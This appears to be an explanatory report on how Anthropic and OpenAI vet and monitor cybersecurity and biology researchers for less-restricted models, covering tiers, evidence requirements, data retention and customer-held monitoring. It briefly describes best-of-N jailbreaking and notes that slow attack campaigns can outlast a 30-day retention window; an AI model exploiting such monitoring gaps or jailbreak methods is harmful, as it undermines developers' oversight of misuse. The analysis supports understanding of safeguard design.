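Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that replaces passwords with stronger sign-in methods. At least one of these methods must be a physical security key that meets the FIDO2 standard. OpenAI required existing individual members to have such a key by October 1, 2026, to keep their access. Applicants can start identity verification only after completing these steps. TechRepublic, in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands*, reports that they must be willing to share extended personally identifying information.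 Passing the identity check does not guarantee approval.

The security key shows OpenAI that whoever signs in later holds the same key, but not who the applicant is. NIST treats this as authentication and grades it on a separate scale from identity checks. OpenAI requires a key whose secret cannot leave the device, so a thief cannot obtain it through a fake login page or copy it from a hacked laptop, which makes approved accounts much harder to steal. Anthropic requires less of Defense Access members for now, but from December 15 they too will need a phishing-resistant login method.

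Organizations apply through a separate process, which OpenAI describes in *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. An administrator submits a form about the organization, its security capabilities and the work it wants to do. Persona, an identity verification company, then emails the organization's contact, who must complete a Know Your Business check, the equivalent of a KYC check for companies. After the check, OpenAI reviews the organization's eligibility and suitability and decides whether to grant Blue, Red or both. Buying OpenAI's services does not guarantee admission.

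Only organizations can apply for Daybreak Red, though OpenAI says some individuals may have access as an exception. Organizations must use single sign-on, which routes every login through a system the employer controls. GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's newest specialized model, requires further approval beyond Red. By default, organizations can use the model through the API only from internet addresses they have registered.

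OpenAI names the factors it considers but publishes much less than Anthropic about which credentials are sufficient. A testing firm can check its credentials against Anthropic's list before applying, but a firm applying for Red has to guess how much evidence is enough. The lack of detail helps OpenAI because a malicious applicant cannot set up a fake company to match a list of accepted credentials.

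The lowest tiers of the two programs also differ in what they unlock. Anthropic's Defense Access gives both individuals and companies access to Mythos 5.2, its most capable cyber model. As of November 30, OpenAI's Blue reduced refusals on older models and on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, kept its standard safeguards, so individuals using it for security work face the same blocks as the public.

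Blue access also adds little offensive capability. *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's August test of advanced requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% with Blue access and 1.5% with public access. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber, which belongs to the Red tier, completed 57.3%. Most of the gain in offensive capability therefore comes with Red access, which individuals cannot apply for.

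Blue can be very useful to defenders in an emergency. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, quoted by Poireault, says it closes a gap that had left responders at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, unable to use frontier models during an attack. But responders benefit only if they already have approval when the attack begins. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access, though quick for vetting, is slow for a team with an intruder in its network.

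Customers who buy the model through a cloud company must still pass these checks. Anthropic vets customers who use Claude through Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry or Amazon's own platform, and requires them to link their cloud account to its portal first. OpenAI also has to approve customers who use Daybreak through Amazon Bedrock. In April 2025, Google offered its experimental security model, Sec-Gemini v1, for research only to selected organizations and professionals, who requested access through a form.

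### A two-person firm applies for Red Team Access

Suppose two people run a company that tests clients' networks, and they want Red Team Access to Claude but have no accreditation. They need an account on Claude Console, Anthropic's service for developers, or on the Enterprise plan, because the other plans allow only Defense Access.

The partners should first check whether they have a recent CVE credit. If either of them has reported a flaw and the public record credits the firm, that one entry meets the evidence requirement for testing firms, even without accreditation. A credit in a partner's personal name would not count, because Anthropic wants proof in the firm's name.

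Without such a credit, they take the route for smaller firms and must provide all of the following:

- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about their testing services, for which the firm's own website is acceptable
- at least two testers with offensive security certifications
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the last 12 months

In a two-person firm, both partners need a certification. The company age requirement stops an attacker from applying with a newly registered company, although the attacker can still wait a year or buy a dormant one. The contract or reference is stronger evidence because it suggests that a real client trusted the firm with its systems.

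The partners also attest to the same security controls as a large firm, including phishing-resistant logins, accounts on the company's domain, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks. A large firm can have a separate department run the background checks, but the partners would be vouching for each other unless they hired an outside company.

While Anthropic reviews the application, the firm receives Defense Access if it qualifies for that tier. It can then use Mythos to analyze malware or confirm vulnerabilities, but only for internal use, which covers security work on its own code and systems as well as independent bug bounty research. This helps the two-person firm only a little, because its business is testing other companies' networks.

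Red Team Access alone would not let the partners use Claude for clients either. That requires a second approval, usually as a managed service, in which clients receive only finished work. The partners can apply for it once they hold any tier, and Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. If Anthropic meets its targets, they could run their first client test with Claude two or three weeks after applying, or later while the backlog lasts. If they start serving clients before the second approval, Anthropic can remove them from the program.

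The firm would have a harder time at OpenAI. Daybreak users may test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but OpenAI's onboarding guide excludes security services that a company offers to outsiders. OpenAI directs companies that offer such services to its separate Daybreak Partner Program.

### Whether the rules favor large firms

One complaint about these programs is that they reward companies for being large and established, and the October rules support it. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that members of Project Glasswing, the first group to receive Mythos from Anthropic, move into the Specialized tier, which has the fewest restrictions. Glasswing's early members included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. Members do not need new approval for current models, while newcomers must pass an in-depth review to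 reach the same tier.

Freelancers are worse off under the new rules in one respect. Until October, an individual could apply for a level that included basic penetration testing, as van de Meer did. Penetration testing now requires Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals. A freelancer can register a company, but a company with one tester cannot meet the requirement for two certified testers, so it would need a CVE credit, an accreditation or one of the other standard proofs. A new firm founded by two experienced testers also cannot use the small-firm route until its first anniversary.

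Defenders of the rules can reply that anyone with a valid ID, a paid plan and real security work can apply for Defense Access and, if approved, use Anthropic's strongest cyber model. The program itself is free, as van de Meer notes, and the decision should take two days. Smaller testing firms have their own route to the next tier. This reply is good for defensive work, because an independent researcher can get the same model as a bank's security team. It is weaker for offensive work, where independent testers compete with firms whose tools they cannot get.

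The evidence requirements favor firms with a public record more than large firms as such. A large company with its own red team must provide several kinds of proof, while a small testing firm with one recent CVE credit needs only that credit. It makes sense to ask more of unknown firms, because an attacker can most easily pose as a new company with no clients. But the requirements also exclude honest newcomers, some of whom are probably better testers than the people admitted.

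Cost is a separate obstacle, and OpenAI has addressed it more directly. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), published on September 3, it committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for people who protect essential services. The subsidy could help a small hospital or water company that cannot afford the models, but it does not help an applicant who fails the eligibility review or a freelancer who wants Red.

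### Refusals

In October, Anthropic listed five considerations that may lead it to refuse an organization. It may decide that the organization's main business is not cyber defense, or be unable to confirm its identity. It considers the legal environment where the organization operates, including the risk that someone could force the organization to hand over its access. It is more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because those customers might use the capabilities for other purposes. It also expects more of applicants for the higher tiers.

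Some of these considerations are unrelated to the applicant's honesty. A well-run security firm could be denied access because of its country or its customers, whatever certificates it holds. Providing every item on the evidence list does not guarantee approval.

Applicants whom Anthropic rejects keep any lower tier they have received and can reapply after seven days. Anthropic recommends reapplying mainly when something has changed or the applicant has stronger evidence. It also suggests checking for mistakes, such as applying from the wrong account or verifying as an individual instead of a business. Applicants cannot correct such mistakes after submitting, so a short wait helps those who made one, but it also lets dishonest applicants revise their story and try again every week.

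OpenAI is stricter about reconsidering its decisions. An applicant can try again if the verification page offers another attempt, but if the account remains ineligible, OpenAI's support staff cannot override the decision or give details about the checks behind it. Secrecy makes the checks harder to defeat, but an honest applicant may never learn whether the problem was a blurry photo, a policy or a software fault.

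Some applicants have described failed verification attempts on OpenAI's community forum. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user reports that Persona confirmed their identity but OpenAI still rejected them as unverified or ineligible. Support staff told the user that they could neither find the cause nor escalate the case. The user, who had passed verification for Anthropic's CVP immediately, suspected a bug. In another thread, *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a user reports about ten failed attempts with an ID card and passport. The user pointed out that Saudi Arabia is on OpenAI's list of supported countries, but that list is for the API in general, and Daybreak is not available in every region, so OpenAI may have applied a rule the user could not see.

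Applicants who are approved have little reason to post, so these threads can't be used to estimate how common such failures are. OpenAI has confirmed at least one fault, a technical problem in its verification process. It removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and apologized. Those users had to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access.

Anthropic's rules also allow it to review, narrow or withdraw approved access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Anthropic writes those policies, judges whether a customer has broken them and decides the penalty. A testing firm that builds its service around Red Team Access therefore risks losing that access if Anthropic mistakes an authorized attack for a real one.

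## How biology researchers and institutions are vetted

Security researchers can apply to Anthropic or OpenAI as individuals, but biologists usually have to apply through an employer. OpenAI's biology programs admit only organizations. Anthropic has described its life sciences program more loosely, as open to "vetted individuals and organizations".

### Why biology programs vet institutions

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an application form, says the company wants to distinguish "credible, well-governed life-sciences users" from people with no scientific need. Neither company has said much about why this requires an institution. One likely reason is that laboratories already have oversight that a developer can rely on. In the United States, an institution that takes federal health research money for work with engineered DNA must have a biosafety committee to review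 its experiments. It usually also has a biosafety officer, locked rooms and a procedure for reporting misconduct.

But these committees review experiments, not conversations with a chatbot. A computational biologist who never handles a pathogen may have little contact with them. Oversight can also miss a trusted insider. The US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefense laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, but he died before any trial.

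Biological misuse is also rarer than hacking and potentially more harmful. Criminals break into computers every day, and most of the damage is limited, but a single release of a contagious pathogen could kill millions. Developers therefore have reason to turn away many legitimate researchers to avoid admitting one dangerous user. Consistent with this reasoning, Anthropic kept research biology away from the public even though its tests placed Mythos 5.1 below the next level of biological risk in its safety policy.

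This is a good argument for strict vetting, but it doesn't show that developers should vet institutions instead of people. An approved university may have hundreds of users, any one of whom could cause the harm. The rarity of attempted attacks also makes vetting hard to evaluate, because there are few cases to learn from. An institutional check admits people who already have equipment, materials and training, and keeps out amateurs. That is sensible if amateurs gain the most dangerous help from a model, but less reassuring if the model mainly gives experts new abilities.

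Another reason is that protecting people against a new pathogen takes much longer than fixing software. A software maker can send a fix to millions of machines within days of learning about a flaw. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, aims to have a vaccine ready 100 days after the world recognizes a new threat. Even if it succeeds, a fast-spreading disease could circulate for more than three months before a vaccine is ready.

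Cybersecurity and biology differ less than they seem to in how easily defenders can fix weaknesses. Hospitals and factories often run software that nobody has updated for years, and masks, ventilation and disease surveillance work against new pathogens. The difference still affects how many people a developer should admit. Each additional defender in cybersecurity may find a flaw that the software's maker can then fix for everyone, but biologists have no comparable list of flaws to fix. This favors a smaller group of users in biology, but doesn't settle whether those users should be institutions.

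Existing oversight is the only argument that favors institutions in particular, and it depends on them extending that oversight to their staff's use of AI. OpenAI's programs try to ensure this by assessing applicants' internal controls.

### OpenAI's four routes

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as having High capability in biology, and turned on stronger safeguards. It has since given researchers several ways to get past some of those safeguards.

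The Life Science Research Special Access Program is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI. An institution requests an application from its account representative, and OpenAI considers its biosafety and security controls and its intended use of the models. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the models still block anything associated with weapons or other acute risks.

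The Trusted Access tier for biology research is easier to enter because organizations without an existing contract can apply under OpenAI's standard services agreement. This tier covers OpenAI's general-purpose models, which it calls "mainline" models. The applicant must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on the organization's behalf. The research must also fit the institution's mission, so a marine biology institute that wanted help with human influenza would presumably have to explain why.

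OpenAI also has the organization attest to its internal controls, including channels for reporting misconduct, regular access reviews, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for insider threats. OpenAI may approve uses ranging from vaccine development and genomics to supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which would include checking a biotech company's science before investing in it. The form does not list which blocked topics become available after approval, so researchers cannot tell beforehand whether the models will answer the question that led them to apply.

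GPT-Rosalind is a separate model that OpenAI built for biology and drug discovery. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced it on April 16 as a preview for business customers in the United States, including Amgen and Moderna. Eligible organizations worldwide have been able to apply since September 11. OpenAI assesses whether the research has a clear public benefit, and whether the organization has good governance and safety oversight and can restrict the model to approved users in a secure setting.

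OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form for the preview, required the organization to designate someone accountable for safety, give access only to people with an approved need and be able to revoke it quickly. The person who submitted the form then had to pass a government ID check and supply basic business information. OpenAI did not ask for the same check on each scientist who would use the model, so it relied on the organization to choose them well.

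Approved organizations get a more specialized model and a less restricted service. GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4, OpenAI's general model at the time, on 6 of 11 tasks in LABBench2, a test of research skills. The largest gain was in designing the DNA and enzymes for a cloning experiment. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied unpublished RNA sequences for a comparison with 57 past scores from human experts. The model's best of ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile in predicting what the sequences do and around the 84th in generating new ones. Counting only the best attempt raises the model's score, but a scientist using the model can also make ten attempts. The launch post has no figures on refusals, so it does not show how much less restricted GPT-Rosalind is than a mainline model.

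Anyone can use the OpenAI plugin that connects a model to more than 50 biological databases and tools, but only approved customers can use it with GPT-Rosalind.

Rosalind Biodefense offers the same model to people building defenses against outbreaks, and OpenAI pays for their access. It considers applications from academic, nonprofit and government-affiliated teams and from mission-driven companies, in any country. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that small and midsized teams can apply. They need a defensive project with a clear public benefit, such as detecting outbreaks early or modeling how a disease spreads. Separately, OpenAI extended access to selected US government and allied partners with approved public health or biodefense missions.

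The first participants include CEPI and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which is studying how AI can help find better drug and vaccine candidates. Fourth Eon Biosecurity is testing the model as a way to detect dangerous orders for synthetic DNA, including designs that resemble nothing in nature. For a small team, the sponsorship may matter as much as the model, because OpenAI began charging its published prices for GPT-Rosalind on October 5.

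### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic started with a small group and has since opened its program to applications. On August 27, 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced that the first participants had enrolled in a program it was developing with the US government. Everyone else working in biology or chemistry would be limited to its Opus models. Five days later, Anthropic named the program and said Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations, and that it was coordinating with the government to admit more in the US and abroad. In September, IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) described the program as invite-only.

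By late November, Anthropic was inviting life sciences researchers to apply. According to its Mythos page, the company offers the current model, Mythos 5.2, to vetted applicants and requires by default that it keep data for 30 days. Anthropic does not list the evidence it accepts or give a target decision time on the page, though it publishes both for cybersecurity. It also does not state there whether the program is still limited to the United States.

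Members use Mythos with biology safeguards that Anthropic designed for professional research and development. The company's tests give some idea of how useful this access is. Many drugs work by attaching to a target in the body, and an early step in making them is designing a molecule that attaches, called a binder. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design protein binders for 12 targets and sent the designs to two outside organizations for laboratory tests. Nearly half worked, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%.

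In a later comparison on binder design, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, which is publicly available, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. If the difference is similarly small in other biological work, approved researchers gain more from the relaxed safeguards than from the stronger model.

### How the US government clears people to handle pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates dozens of pathogens and toxins that could threaten public health or agriculture, including Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it together. Unlike the AI programs, it vets the institution and then every person who will have access:

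1. The laboratory registers with one of the two agencies. It lists the pathogens, the rooms, the planned work and the people involved, and appoints a Responsible Official who answers for compliance.
2. Government inspectors visit the laboratory and review its plans for biosafety, security and emergencies.
3. Each person who needs access sends fingerprints and personal details to the FBI, which searches criminal, immigration and terrorism records. Federal law excludes several groups, such as fugitives, people with serious criminal convictions and unlawful drug users.
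4. The agency approves or denies that person. Approval lasts at most three years, after which the FBI repeats the check.
5. For the most dangerous agents, called Tier 1, the laboratory must also assess each person's suitability before they start and continue to monitor them afterward.

A registered laboratory also needs approval before it sends a listed pathogen to another one, and it must report any theft or loss.

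The FBI's check is good at finding people with a disqualifying record, but it cannot detect someone with no such record who intends harm, so the rules for Tier 1 agents add continued monitoring by colleagues and supervisors. The program also covers only the possession, use and transfer of listed agents. Nobody needs clearance to read about Ebola virus or ask an AI model about it, and a virologist who studies an unlisted virus has no clearance to show.

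### How DNA synthesis companies screen customers

Biologists often order DNA from companies that manufacture it to a given sequence. Because someone could use such DNA to rebuild a dangerous virus, many of these companies screen both orders and customers. US government guidance from 2010, which the government revised in 2023, recommends this, and members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, commit to a common procedure. The guidance does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it. A typical order goes through these steps:

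1. The company confirms the customer's name, institution and address, and checks them against government lists of people and organizations it may not supply.
2. Software compares the ordered sequence with the genes of known dangerous pathogens and toxins.
3. If the sequence matches, staff look more closely at the customer. They may ask what the DNA is for, look for publications on the subject, or contact the institution's biosafety officer.
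4. If they are still not satisfied, they refuse the order and can report it to the FBI.

Most orders match nothing dangerous, so most customers never reach the third step. This saves effort and lets staff ask a more specific question: why this laboratory needs this gene. A biosafety officer can then confirm or deny the answer. An AI developer that approves an organization for a year of research has to ask about the organization's plans in general. Outsiders have tested how often companies' customer checks fail.

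### What AI developers cannot check

The three systems collect different evidence about the same kind of customer:

| | Select Agent Program | DNA synthesis screening | OpenAI's biology programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | FBI check on everyone with access | Identity of the customer | Identity of the person applying |
| Institution | Registration and inspection | Affiliation and delivery address | Affiliation, mission and attested controls |
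| Activity | Listed pathogens and approved work | The exact sequence ordered | Described research purpose |
| Repetition | At least every three years for each person | With each order | Updates from the customer, and further documents on request |

A private company cannot search the criminal and terrorism records that the FBI checks for the Select Agent Program, and it lacks a government inspector's right to enter laboratories. Governments could check applicants on developers' behalf. Anthropic developed its program with the US government but has not announced any background checks on biologists.

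DNA companies have an advantage over AI developers because they sell a physical product. They can compare an order letter by letter with the genome of a known virus and refuse to ship it to a private home. When someone asks an AI model a question, the developer has no delivery address to check and often nothing like a DNA sequence to compare with known threats.

Developers can see how a user's work develops, which is evidence the older systems lack. A developer may see months of questions, if its rules let it keep and read them, while a DNA company sees a single order and may not know what the customer bought from a competitor. AI vetting can therefore reasonably be lighter at the start than select-agent clearance, provided someone reviews what approved users do later.

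### Managed access to specialized biological tools

Besides chatbots, biologists use AI models trained on protein structures or DNA sequences. These models can predict a protein's shape or write a new genome sequence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit that also works on biological threats, has proposed managed access for such tools. Developers would leave low-risk tools open and check the users of riskier ones, with stricter checks for tools that could do more harm.

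The proposal extends trusted-access tiers to biology, where the developers are very different. University laboratories make many of the tools and publish them for anyone to download, as journals and funders often expect. A small laboratory has no department to verify users, and it cannot withdraw a model that people have already copied. Managed access would therefore require someone to host the tools and check users for the laboratories. A shared service could do this for many tools and spare researchers from proving their identity to each developer, but a mistake by that service would give a malicious user access to every tool it hosts.

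Some developers have already tried partial versions. When Google DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and the molecules they attach to, it gave the trained weights only to academics who requested them for noncommercial work. Those terms also protected a commercial interest, so they are weak evidence of how a security check would perform. The Arc Institute, a research nonprofit in California, published the weights of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, but left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data.

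Others want to control the data before anyone trains a model on it. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that more than 100 scientists from several countries have called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data used to train AI. This approach leaves less to guard, since only a small part of biological data bears directly on making a pathogen more dangerous. It also works for tools that their makers intend to publish. But virologists need that data to develop vaccines, so someone would still have to vet the people who use it. Controls on new data also don't restrict data that is already public.

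### A virologist whose university has no contract

Suppose a virologist at an American university wants to design a protein that attaches to the surface of Nipah virus, which causes deadly brain infections. The protein could be the beginning of a treatment. The university has no contract with OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic included a Nipah protein among the targets in its tests of this kind of design, and Mythos 5.1's designs attached about ten times more tightly than the best entries in a public competition that aimed at the same site.

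The virologist can start for free. Under Anthropic's *Team plan for scientists terms*, principal investigators (the scientists who lead research groups) at accredited universities and nonprofit institutes can join. *Claude Team plan for scientists* sets a minimum of one seat, so a lab head can join without waiting for the rest of the university. But the plan did not unlock professional biology when it launched, so Fable would pass the Nipah question to an Opus model, which has its own biology safeguards.

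To get access to Mythos, the virologist would apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program. Being a verified principal investigator should help, because Anthropic has already confirmed the virologist's affiliation. But Anthropic has not promised that this is enough, and the university itself may have to apply.

The virologist cannot use OpenAI's Special Access Program because the university has no service agreement or account representative. The Trusted Access tier is open in principle, but applicants must declare that they have authority to sign for their organization and have obtained all internal approvals. Professors usually cannot sign contracts for their universities, so the virologist would have to persuade the university's legal or research office to accept OpenAI's terms. Someone would also have to take responsibility for watching for insider threats. For a single project, making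 these arrangements could easily take longer than OpenAI's own review.

GPT-Rosalind involves a similar institutional commitment, plus payment for the model. Rosalind Biodefense is the better choice here because a Nipah virus treatment is plainly defensive and OpenAI would pay. A colleague who studies how bat viruses evolve, with no product in mind, would fit the program's aims less easily.

OpenAI also has a program for individual academics. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, faculty and postdoctoral researchers qualify if they have published in an eligible field, such as biology, within the past three years. These conditions concern academic standing rather than biosafety, so admission probably does not relax the biology safeguards.

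Researchers have complained about this gap on OpenAI's community forum. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a user writes that researchers outside the United States often pay for their own accounts because their universities have no budget for one. The user suggests that OpenAI accept an institutional ID, email address or web page as proof. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, another user writes that Trusted Access seemed to be available only in the United States, or at least hard for individuals to get. Two posts are too few to show how common the problem is, but OpenAI's rules make it likely for anyone who works alone or pays for their own account.

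The suggested evidence would show that someone works at a university, but not that the university knows about the project or would notice misuse. OpenAI wants that assurance from institutional applicants. A letter from a biosafety officer could provide some of it without a contract, much as it does when a DNA company has doubts about an order.

Nipah virus is on the select agent list, so if a virologist works with the live virus, the FBI has already checked their record and the government has inspected their laboratory. OpenAI's published requirements for biology applicants do not mention this clearance. A scientist whom the government trusts with the virus could therefore still be unable to get a model's help in designing a treatment for it because they lack a signature from their university's legal office.

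## What approved users must accept and how they are watched

Vetting covers an applicant only at the time they apply. Later, someone can steal the account, an employee can lend it to a friend, or the company can use it for work it never described. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on September 1, 2026, reports that some recent attempts at misuse involved stolen or misappropriated credentials of business customers. Even perfect vetting would not have helped, because those customers were honest. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore attach conditions to approval and monitor what approved accounts do. Anthropic's rules for its Cyber Verification Program (CVP) are more detailed than OpenAI's rules.

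### Protecting the account

Phishing-resistant login, such as with a security key, stops thieves from taking over an approved account through a fake login page. On June 1, 2026, OpenAI began requiring it for individuals using its most permissive cyber models. Organizations could instead attest that their single sign-on system had the same protection.

An API key works for anyone who copies it, and programmers sometimes publish keys by accident along with their code. The CVP limits keys to seven days, but an attacker with a stolen key and an automated agent can do a lot in that time. On December 15, 2026, when phishing-resistant login becomes compulsory for Defense Access, Anthropic will also stop accepting API keys from those members' Claude Console workspaces. Members of the two higher tiers already have to turn keys off there. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation instead, in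 which the customer's cloud system confirms the identity of the program requesting access, and the program gets a credential that soon expires.

The higher tiers also require accounts on the company's domain and devices that the company controls, so the company can cut off access when an employee leaves. Limits on outgoing network traffic reduce the chance that an AI agent testing the company's servers will connect to someone else's. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection. Malware protection matters because an attacker who has infected an approved user's laptop can wait for the user to log in.

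### Limiting who shares the access

The caps of 75 users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access stop a company from gradually giving access to everyone who finds the ordinary model frustrating. They also limit the damage if the company chooses its users badly. On Claude Console, every administrator of the organization takes up a seat, even one who does no security work. If the company exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose CVP access until it removes someone. Anthropic suggests Defense Access, which has no cap, for security staff and for developers who do some security work.

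A workspace is a separate area of a customer's account with its own users and settings. Administrators cannot turn on CVP access in the default workspace and must create or choose another. Without this separation, a company could accidentally run its public customer-service chatbot with its penetration testers' permissions, giving any stranger who used it access to a model with relaxed safeguards. Anthropic also advises members with several tiers to keep each in its own workspace, role or cloud account. Companies on the Team plan cannot separate users in this way, so they may not serve customers from an approved organization until Anthropic approves that service.

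### Working for clients

The second approval that CVP members need before they serve clients applies to one service or product at a time, and Anthropic's rules depend on who directs the model:

| Type of use | Who directs the model | What the customer gets | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The member's staff | No customer involved | Allowed in every tier |
| Managed service | The member's staff | Finished work that staff have reviewed | Open to applications |
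| Constrained product | Software the member has built | The product's results, without the model's raw output | Open for Defense Access only, with data retention |
| Unconstrained product | The customer, for example by writing prompts | Direct use of the model | Not yet available |

If a member of a trusted-access program lets its customers prompt the model, they get most of the access a vetted user has without being vetted, and the member is in effect reselling its approval. In a managed service, the member's staff use the model on the client's behalf. A dishonest client could still ask them to test a system that belongs to someone else, so they have to check who owns it.

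A constrained product may have no person in that position, which is probably why Anthropic allows only defensive constrained products and insists on keeping the data. The applicant must explain how customers interact with the product, and name a security contact and a company officer who signs off. The rules exclude security assistants that customers can question in their own words, which are a popular kind of product.

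### From a flag to a penalty

LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) described the CVP's October expansion as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance in return for models without filters. Some filters remain, but the surveillance is a real condition of membership. By April 2026 Anthropic had completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. In June it began requiring retention for its most capable models, even from business customers whose contracts normally provide for zero data retention (ZDR), under which Anthropic stores no prompts or answers. The process works as follows:

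1. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days. This applies to all Fable and Mythos models, which Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists by name. CVP members must by default also accept retention on the Opus and Sonnet models in the program.
2. Automated systems search the stored data for patterns. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also look harmless one request at a time.
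3. If the systems flag something, one of a small group of approved reviewers can read the conversation. Anthropic's staff cannot read stored conversations by default, and a tamper-proof log records every time a reviewer does.
4. Anthropic decides what to do. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes responses that range from steering the model's answer to action against the account. In the CVP, Anthropic can also narrow a member's access or withdraw it. The program's rules do not promise a warning first.
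5. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years.

Monitoring approved users is harder than monitoring the public because much of their legitimate work looks like an attack. A red team may write exploits all day, and a reviewer who reads the conversation may be unable to tell whether the target's owner agreed to the test. The reviewer could ask the company for its written authorization. An attacker who works slowly also has an advantage, because Anthropic will have deleted the early steps of a campaign a month later if they raised no flag.

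### Why Amazon Bedrock customers have had limited access

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to several developers' models through a service called Amazon Bedrock. Customers' prompts to earlier Claude models stayed inside AWS and never reached Anthropic. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that customers could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Bedrock only if they let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days with human review. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* objected that Bedrock was no longer a neutral broker between customers and developers.

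AWS has since changed the arrangement. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS itself keeps Fable traffic for up to 30 days, may have its own staff review what a classifier flags, and does not share the data with Anthropic. This protects customers' privacy but prevents Anthropic from investigating a suspicious account by reading its conversations.

CVP membership by default requires human review of automated flags, and Anthropic says it limits access on Bedrock because Bedrock does not support such review. This is hard to reconcile with AWS's description of reviews by its own staff. Either those reviews do not meet the program's needs or one company's documentation is out of date. In any case, the same well-credentialed security team could be eligible for the CVP through Anthropic's own platform but not through Bedrock, so vetting alone was evidently not enough for Anthropic to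 relax its safeguards.

Anthropic makes an exception for organizations it has exempted from data retention. They can join through Bedrock and use every model in the program, including Mythos, with zero retention for internal work. Anthropic therefore admits some Bedrock customers whose conversations nobody stores, while excluding others whose conversations AWS keeps for a month. That may be reasonable if it exempts only organizations it has strong grounds to trust. But it has given up searching for patterns across these users' requests, and relies on vetting and on classifiers that check each request as it arrives.

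### The conflict with confidentiality

Security teams have unusually good reasons not to want an AI developer to store their prompts. A researcher who finds a flaw often gives the software's maker 90 days to fix it before publishing, so a log kept for 30 days could contain working details of unfixed flaws. If many researchers use the same model, their combined logs would be a valuable target for spies. Penetration testers also handle maps of clients' networks and sometimes clients' passwords, and their contracts may forbid them to share either.

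Companies in regulated industries have similar problems. Customers told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal documents, drug-safety reports and other non-public information. A company that lets a new supplier store its data may also have to notify all its customers and change its contracts. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that complaints from businesses led Anthropic to back away from the requirement. In August, OpenAI had announced Private Safety Processing, a system for monitoring safety without retaining customers' prompts and outputs.

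For banks, control over the data matters as much as how long it is kept. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a financial industry group, worked with Anthropic on Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes the group's president, Scott DePasquale, as saying they had to define who holds the data and the encryption keys, what automated systems can access, and when a person may look at the data.

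### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), continues the monitoring but leaves the data with the customer. Anthropic announced it on September 1, 2026, and *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on November 24 that it had entered public beta for eligible organizations. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Bedrock supports EFS and that Microsoft Foundry will follow. Anthropic's CVP rules still describe EFS as a future option, so it is unclear whether Bedrock customers can already use it to join the program.

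Under EFS, the customer keeps its prompts and outputs in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems examine a rolling window of this data for signs of stolen credentials or serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic runs these systems on its own platform, and the cloud provider runs them on Bedrock. When the systems find something, they create a Safety Case, an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team receives the alert, looks up the conversations in its own storage and works out what happened. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot read the conversations.

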